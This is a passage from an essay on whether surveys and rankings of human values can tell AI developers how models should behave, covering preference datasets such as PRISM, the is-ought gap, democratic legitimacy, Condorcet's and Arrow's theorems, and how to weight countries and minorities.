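Developers often train models on people's choices between two responses instead of on questionnaires. Yao and colleagues used an existing dataset, PRISM, to examine whether such choices reveal values. PRISM's 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, described their backgrounds and preferences, then talked to various language models and rated the responses. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, with participants' comments about why they preferred one response to another.

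Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons in comments on conversations where participants had set out to discuss values or controversial topics. Helpfulness appeared in 55.7% of the comments, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%. Only 11.4% tied the preference to values. That share didn't rise steadily with the difference in values between the two responses. It was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%, going from the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference to the quarter with the largest.

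The 11.4% figure measures how often people mention values, but values may affect their choices more often. For example, a devout person may call a response "helpful" because it takes her faith seriously. Still, a developer who treats every preference as an expression of certain values would often be wrong, and could train a model to write well while believing that the model was learning a culture.

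People can reach the same conclusion from different values. In one pair of responses, a Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean wrote about accurate and verifiable information, while the Chinese participant wrote about public safety and social order.

Yao and colleagues recommend asking people to rank the values behind each answer. A language model rated 95.3% of the written responses as consistent with the writer's ranked values. When the researchers swapped each writer's top two values, this fell to 84.5%, so the order carries some information. But most responses were compatible with either order, and the model rated only 34.9% as clearly following the original one. Some agreement was also to be expected, because participants had ranked their values just before writing and were told to follow the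 ranking.

The sample also limits these findings. Local annotation companies recruited the participants, who had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, and the researchers sought a broad mix of people rather than an exact cross-section of each country. The most important limit is that participants wrote what someone should do. Re³Culture therefore leaves open the last section's question about values and behaviour, such as whether a man who puts family duty first in a written answer actually gives up a job abroad to look after his parents.

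### Asking people what AI should prioritise

Researchers can ask people what they want from AI instead of inferring it from their general values. The inference may be wrong, since someone who values adventure in her own life may want a cautious medical chatbot.

For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans, a group of online workers, and people who develop AI how important various values are for responsible AI. According to Yun and colleagues' summary, the public prioritised safety, privacy and performance. The developers rated the values as less important overall but put more emphasis on fairness.

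Developers' lower ratings overall may reflect only how they use the scale. The emphasis on fairness is a difference in priorities that a company might miss if it consulted only its own staff. The study covered only Americans, so it cannot show whether people elsewhere would choose differently.

Yao and colleagues also asked people in their four Asian countries how necessary it was for language models to fit their culture's values, and more than 80% considered it at least somewhat necessary. But respondents didn't have to weigh cultural fit against accuracy or safety, so their answers don't show how much priority they would give it.

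*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked visitors to a website to choose who a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. The website collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. On average, visitors preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan and Indonesia.

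These priorities concern one kind of emergency, so they can't be read as a general ranking of values for AI. The visitors were also volunteers, and 40 million decisions can't correct for the people who never visited the site. As in the test of GPT-4o on human lives, the question format affected the answers. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option of treating people equally, and most respondents chose it over favouring people by characteristics such as sex or social status.

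AI companies have also run smaller exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic turned the popular proposals into a list of principles and trained an experimental model on them. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for its Claude models.

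In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank possible responses to sensitive requests. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* reports that people mostly agreed with the document and that the company changed some passages where they did not. People ranking whole responses may prefer one for its clarity rather than its values, a weakness Yao and colleagues also found in PRISM. Voting on rules avoids that problem, but a rule that most people like in the abstract may divide them when it is applied to a particular request. In both exercises, the company decided which of the public's answers to adopt.

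## Whether a ranking of values can say how AI should behave

The Singaporean teachers in Schwartz and Bardi's data rated security at 4.71 on average and self-direction at 3.97. Suppose a company therefore makes its chatbot favour security in Singapore. When a 24-year-old there asks whether to leave a civil service job and open a restaurant, the chatbot leans towards advising them to stay. The company needs several further premises to get from a fact about people's values to a rule for how its chatbot should behave.

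### The steps in the argument

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. On average, people here rank A above B.
2. If people rank A above B, that is a reason for others to put A above B when they act.
3. An order that people give for their own lives also applies to a system that serves someone else.
4. An order that holds in general also holds in the case at hand.
5. The average order represents the population.
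6. People here who rank B above A have no claim that outweighs it.
7. Therefore, AI systems used here should put A above B.

A survey can support only the first line. Even if that line is true and the measurement problems described in earlier sections make no difference, the conclusion doesn't follow without the next five lines.

### From what people value to what anyone ought to do

The philosopher David Hume observed that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this to AI, arguing that no amount of data on people's choices and rankings can show what they ought to have chosen. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because people may be mistaken.

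The problem came up with Delphi, a model trained on many people's moral judgments. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its developers distinguish "people think abandoning babies is bad", a claim about beliefs, from "abandoning babies is bad", a claim about conduct. They say they built Delphi on claims about beliefs. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) asks what a machine should then do if 70% of annotators think an action is right and 30% think it is wrong. These figures could be a reason to perform the action, to let the user decide, or to avoid anything that nearly a third of people think is wrong.

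*What should AI see?* (2022) makes a similar point about the Moral Machine. Asking people to choose between athletes and homeless people may teach us something about the respondents, but a car might violate human rights just by sorting pedestrians this way.

Surveys are still relevant if Hume is right, but anyone who acts on them needs a principle that connects the facts to conduct, such as "a town should build the park that most residents want". *The Specification Trap* objects that assuming a moral framework and using data to fill in the details only moves the is-ought gap to the assumption. That is true, but every argument about how AI should behave makes some moral assumption, including arguments against using surveys. The assumption therefore needs to be plausible. The usual ones are that people have a right to a say in how powerful systems treat them, and that the judgments of many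 people are evidence of what is right.

### The argument from legitimacy

Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else of it by reason and evidence. Building that theory into AI would therefore impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He looks instead for a fair way to choose principles, and thinks that voting can make them legitimate because people will have actively endorsed them.

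Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine what this argument needs. One of their examples is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its user can easily buy meat elsewhere, nobody has coerced her, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, the people who chose its rules may be coercing her. Defenders of public input must then show four things:

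- An AI system's rules can coerce its users.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure would justify it.
- Leaving the rules to experts could not prevent it.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four. For example, letting people choose among assistants with different rules could prevent coercion without a vote. A democratic procedure also needs rules about who votes and how to count the votes, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject those rules.

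Even if the argument succeeds, a values survey is not a democratic procedure. The teachers in Singapore rated the principles that guide their own lives as part of psychological research. They weren't choosing rules for an AI, and rating a value highly doesn't mean agreeing that an AI should follow it. They also had no chance to debate the alternatives or reverse the result.

Defenders of public input usually ask for much more than a survey. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control depends on who takes part at which stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favours written principles over training on crowdworkers' choices, because the public can read the principles and argue about them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) draws on the law, which democratic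 societies already use to weigh conflicting values openly and accountably, at least in principle.

These proposals give people some control over the rules, which a survey does not. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats power as legitimate when the public recognises it as justified. By that standard, a company could reproduce a country's priorities perfectly and still lack legitimacy if people there do not accept that it should be making the decision.

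A legitimate procedure can also produce bad rules. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. Legitimacy is at most a reason to follow a decision, and it can compete with other reasons, such as the harm the decision would do.

### The argument from many judgments

The other argument treats people's judgments as evidence. Its mathematical basis is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between two answers, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Then the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

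| Voters | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 60% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 51% | 74% |
| 101 | 40% | 2% |

The benefit of a larger group depends on people being right more often than not. If they tend to be wrong, as in the last row, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

Independence is also hard to satisfy. People in one country have often learned their values from the same schools, religions and newspapers, so they may share the same mistakes. If whether one person is right correlates at .10 with whether any other person is right, the share who are right varies at least as much as it would among ten independent voters, however many people answer. Steingrüber and Baum note that weaker versions of the theorem exist, but defenders would have to show that AI alignment satisfies those conditions. Experts could also vote among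 themselves and claim the same benefit.

The theorem assumes a correct answer. If there is one correct order of security and self-direction, and two countries rank them in opposite ways, at least one country is wrong. The argument therefore gives little support for having a chatbot follow each country's own order. If anything, it supports using priorities on which very different countries agree, provided the questionnaire itself didn't produce the agreement. Local orders would carry more weight if the right answer depended on local conditions that residents know best. For example, leaving a secure job is riskier where unemployment benefits are low.

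Values surveys also don't ask the kind of question the theorem requires. If Ana says that adventure is important in her life and Ben says that it isn't in his, neither is mistaken. The answers can mislead even as evidence of what is good for the respondents themselves. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may come to want less. If people who have never had much independence rate it low, their answer is only weak evidence that having more wouldn't make them better off.

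### Values for one's own life and rules for serving others

Power ranks last in most countries, but this doesn't show that AI systems everywhere should treat it as the least important value, as the argument implies. People who rate power low report that wealth and authority are not important goals in their own lives. Their ratings don't show how they want a chatbot to treat someone else who seeks money or authority, such as a shopkeeper negotiating a cheaper lease or a nurse applying to run her ward. They may be happy for it to help, or they may want it to be more careful than a human adviser because it could help thousands of ambitious people at once.

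Benevolence, which usually ranks first, is also hard to apply to AI. In Schwartz's theory it means concern for the people one is often in contact with. For a chatbot, those people are its users. If it favoured them as a mother favours her children, it might help them jump the queue for a hospital appointment.

People usually judge someone doing a job by the standards of the job. A librarian in a town that prizes tradition should still find a reader the modern novel he asks for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) similarly argues that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, so a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road and a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. In this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It respects the person's values, leaves hard choices to them, and may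 refuse to help them harm others.

Such an assistant would respond to the young Singaporean differently than the company's chatbot would. It might go through the restaurant's likely costs and ask whether he could return to the civil service and what he hopes to gain. It would have no reason to favour security just because schoolteachers in his country rate it highly.

People can also disagree about what makes a good assistant. Leaving hard choices to the individual is closer to self-direction than to conformity. In families where parents help choose a career, people may expect an assistant to ask what the parents think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to settle such norms collectively.

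Surveys could contribute by asking directly about AI's role. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses how PRISM's 1,500 participants responded when asked to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave. Their answers are about AI, but they are rough. They averaged 40 words, and the median participant spent 13 minutes on a survey of about 20 questions, so the study treats them as "top of mind" preferences.

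### What an order leaves open in a particular case

Even a suitable order of values doesn't say how much of one value is worth giving up for another. Suppose an action would gain an amount s of security and cost an amount f of freedom, and a person gives these values the weights w₁ and w₂. The action is worthwhile for that person if

w₁s > w₂f.

Ranking security first means only that its weight, w₁, is greater than freedom's weight, w₂. Even if security has twice the weight, an action is a mistake when it reduces freedom by more than twice as much as it increases security.

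A father who puts security above freedom might ask a chatbot to help keep his 17-year-old daughter safe. Sharing her location during a week alone in the mountains could save her life and limits her freedom only slightly. Reading all her messages every day might add very little safety and take away most of her privacy. He could want the location sharing and reject the message reading without contradicting his ranking.

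A ranking settles every case only if the smallest gain in the higher value outweighs any loss of the lower one. Hardly anyone would accept that about security and freedom. Average ratings can't show how much weight each value should get, because respondents don't say how much of one value they would give up for another. The teachers' ratings of 4.71 for security and 3.97 for self-direction do not mean that security is worth 1.19 times as much.

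Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the names of values are also too vague to guide a model. One person may take "honesty" to mean admitting how weak the evidence is, while another may take it to mean saying what they really feel even when it is risky. Klingefjord and colleagues also object to averaging values or voting on them, because people live in different circumstances and averaging discards the knowledge of which value suits which situation.

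Their alternative starts with an interview. They asked 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. An interviewer based on GPT-4 asked participants what they would pay attention to in such a choice. The interviewer turned general positions into concrete criteria, such as whether the answer helps the girl find people with more life experience to talk to.

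Participants then read short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow between the two values for that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought their own value had a fair position. To find the leading values, the researchers used a method from web search that also counts indirect support. The value mentioned most often by women who had considered an abortion ranked at the top, although nobody had named these women as experts in advance.

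This comes much closer to guiding a particular answer than a ranking of ten words does. But GPT-4 wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect good storytelling. Showing half the participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction would test this. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from the model. They also raise the problem of roles again, acknowledging that the best values for an AI system may differ from those of a person, such as a therapist, in the same situation.

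One of their results counts slightly against the idea that values depend heavily on context. Participants endorsed values that people had described for a different request about as often as values described for their own request (38.3% against 38.2%). However, the researchers had selected values similar to the participant's own, so the comparison is weak evidence about values in general.

Yao and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers only weakly matched their judgments of concrete cases, which also suggests that a general ranking of values leaves most questions about how AI should behave unanswered.

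### Combining many orders into one

Suppose a company wants one order of safety, freedom and fairness for a whole country, and the population consists of three equal groups.

| Group | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Freedom | Fairness |
| 2 | Freedom | Fairness | Safety |
| 3 | Fairness | Safety | Freedom |

Groups 1 and 3 rank safety above freedom, groups 1 and 2 rank freedom above fairness, and groups 2 and 3 rank fairness above safety. Each of these preferences has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle, so there is no consistent majority ranking even though each group's own ranking is consistent.

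The company could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining value, but whoever chose the order of the votes would then decide the result. If the first vote is between safety and freedom, fairness wins in the end. If it is between freedom and fairness, safety wins, and if it is between fairness and safety, freedom wins.

Cycles cannot occur if the values lie along a line and everyone prefers values closer to their own position. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, where cycles can occur. For example, if safety, freedom and fairness are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the three groups are at 10, 130 and 250 degrees, and each group prefers the values nearest to it, the result is the table above. Real cycles seem to be rare, and none can occur between benevolence and power if nearly everyone agrees on their order. Cycles are easier to imagine among values in the middle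 of the order, where people disagree more.

A different way of counting might seem to solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that none does so without some cost. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions in a discussion of AI. With at least two people and three options, one might want a rule for combining rankings to meet these requirements:

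- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It produces a complete order without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group order puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet every one of a few reasonable conditions. Majority voting fails to produce an order when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count, which gives points for each position, always produces an order (with possible ties), but a third option can change which of two others ranks higher. Suppose three people rank safety first, freedom second and fairness third, and two rank freedom first, fairness second and safety third. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, freedom gets 7 points, safety 6 and fairness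 2. If fairness is dropped from the list, safety beats freedom by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

This matters when developers train models on people's choices between two responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF with comparisons from many people is equivalent to a Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research on when such methods violate principles like Arrow's.

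A reasonable compromise is still possible under the theorem, but a developer has to decide which requirement to give up. The survey data can't settle that choice. The theorem doesn't cover averages of ratings, because they also use the strength of people's preferences, but these averages depend on people using the rating scale in the same way.

### Whose priorities count

A company that combines the views of several countries must also decide how much weight to give each of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by John Harsanyi, which says that, under certain assumptions, a group's overall preference must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences:

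U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem does not fix the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should assign the same probability to being each one.

The choice of weights can reverse the result, as in this invented example.

| Country | Population | Users of the system | Share putting safety above freedom |
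|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 10 million | 70% |
| B | 10 million | 8 million | 35% |
| C | 10 million | 8 million | 35% |

If the three countries count equally, 47% put safety first, so freedom ranks higher. If every resident counts equally, 64% do, so safety ranks higher. If every user counts equally, 48% do, and freedom ranks higher again.

Each method has a drawback. Giving countries equal weight makes one resident of country B count as much as ten residents of country A. Weighting by population lets country A decide every question on which its people largely agree. Counting only users excludes people who cannot afford the system but may still be affected by it. Schwartz and Bardi's baseline gives countries equal weight. This suits a study of how countries vary, but it does not justify treating the baseline as a fair vote.

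Gabriel leaves open whether individuals or states should have the votes. He also cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents in which Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Under every method, a country that nobody surveys gets no weight.

### People who disagree with their country

Even a fair national ranking will suit some residents badly, because values differ so much within a country. If 60% of a population put tradition above self-direction, a chatbot that follows the national ranking has the wrong priority for the other 40%.

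For personal advice, the easiest solution is to ask the user. The young Singaporean can say what matters to him, and his answer is better evidence of his priorities than his nationality is. But some decisions, such as which posts a platform removes, have to be the same for everyone, and these raise the question of what the majority may impose.

Gabriel accepts that AI might follow the principles of justice that a society endorses, but only up to a point, because widespread support doesn't make an oppressive practice acceptable. People also have preferences about others' private lives, including their sexuality, and an AI system that simply added these up could restrict the freedom of the people concerned.

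Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs can each accept for their own reasons, and considers human rights the most promising example. People can agree on such principles without ranking their values the same way. A devout traditionalist may oppose torture because life is sacred, and a liberal because it violates a person's freedom. Gabriel also considers what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or their place in society. Someone who might turn out to belong to a minority has a reason to want minorities protected.

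This approach may not settle much. Gabriel notes that people widely accept rights against violence, but these offer little guidance on what an AI system should do in other cases. Rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support. Steingrüber and Baum raise the same worry about democratic procedures, which may produce agreement only on a minimum too thin to regulate AI. They suggest combining expert judgment with public input, along with safeguards to keep a few very similar systems from dominating the market.

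Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to equal weighting when a minority bears the harm. If most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their majority view will probably reproduce them. A developer could instead choose annotators from the groups most affected, or give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. The second rule needs a limit, because the strongest objection may come from someone who hates how his neighbours live. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards that people could justify to everyone affected and that nobody could reasonably reject. Such standards would exclude his objection if it rests only on disapproval, but people will disagree about what is reasonable.

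### Uses that remain

Rankings can help detect a model's cultural skew, because this requires only comparing its answers with people's. The skew is a fault if we also accept the modest premise that a company offering a system worldwide should not present one region's priorities as everyone's. The company could respond by making the model ask more questions or explain its assumptions, rather than copy each country's ranking.

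The comparison covers only what a model says. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that a model's answers may not predict its behaviour when it acts as an agent. It also cites research in which people's answers to hypothetical moral problems differed more from their behaviour when the problems gave less context. A sensible next step would be to send the model the same request with different countries named, and compare the advice.

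Surveys can also show where users are likely to object to a default. If a share p of people rank A above B and the rest rank B above A, the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree is 2p(1 − p). This is 18% for a 90 to 10 split and 50% for an even split. Developers need individual answers rather than averages to calculate it. Where disagreement is common, they could let users choose a setting or hold a public discussion before fixing a rule.

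A values questionnaire can help organisers choose participants for such a discussion. A panel that matches the census in age, sex and education may still include very few people who put tradition first. Organisers who check beforehand can invite more of them without having to decide how much anyone's values should count in the outcome.

Finally, survey ratings can be evidence against false claims about what people want. For example, a company might defend a chatbot that discourages independent choices in Singapore by claiming that people there don't care about independence.
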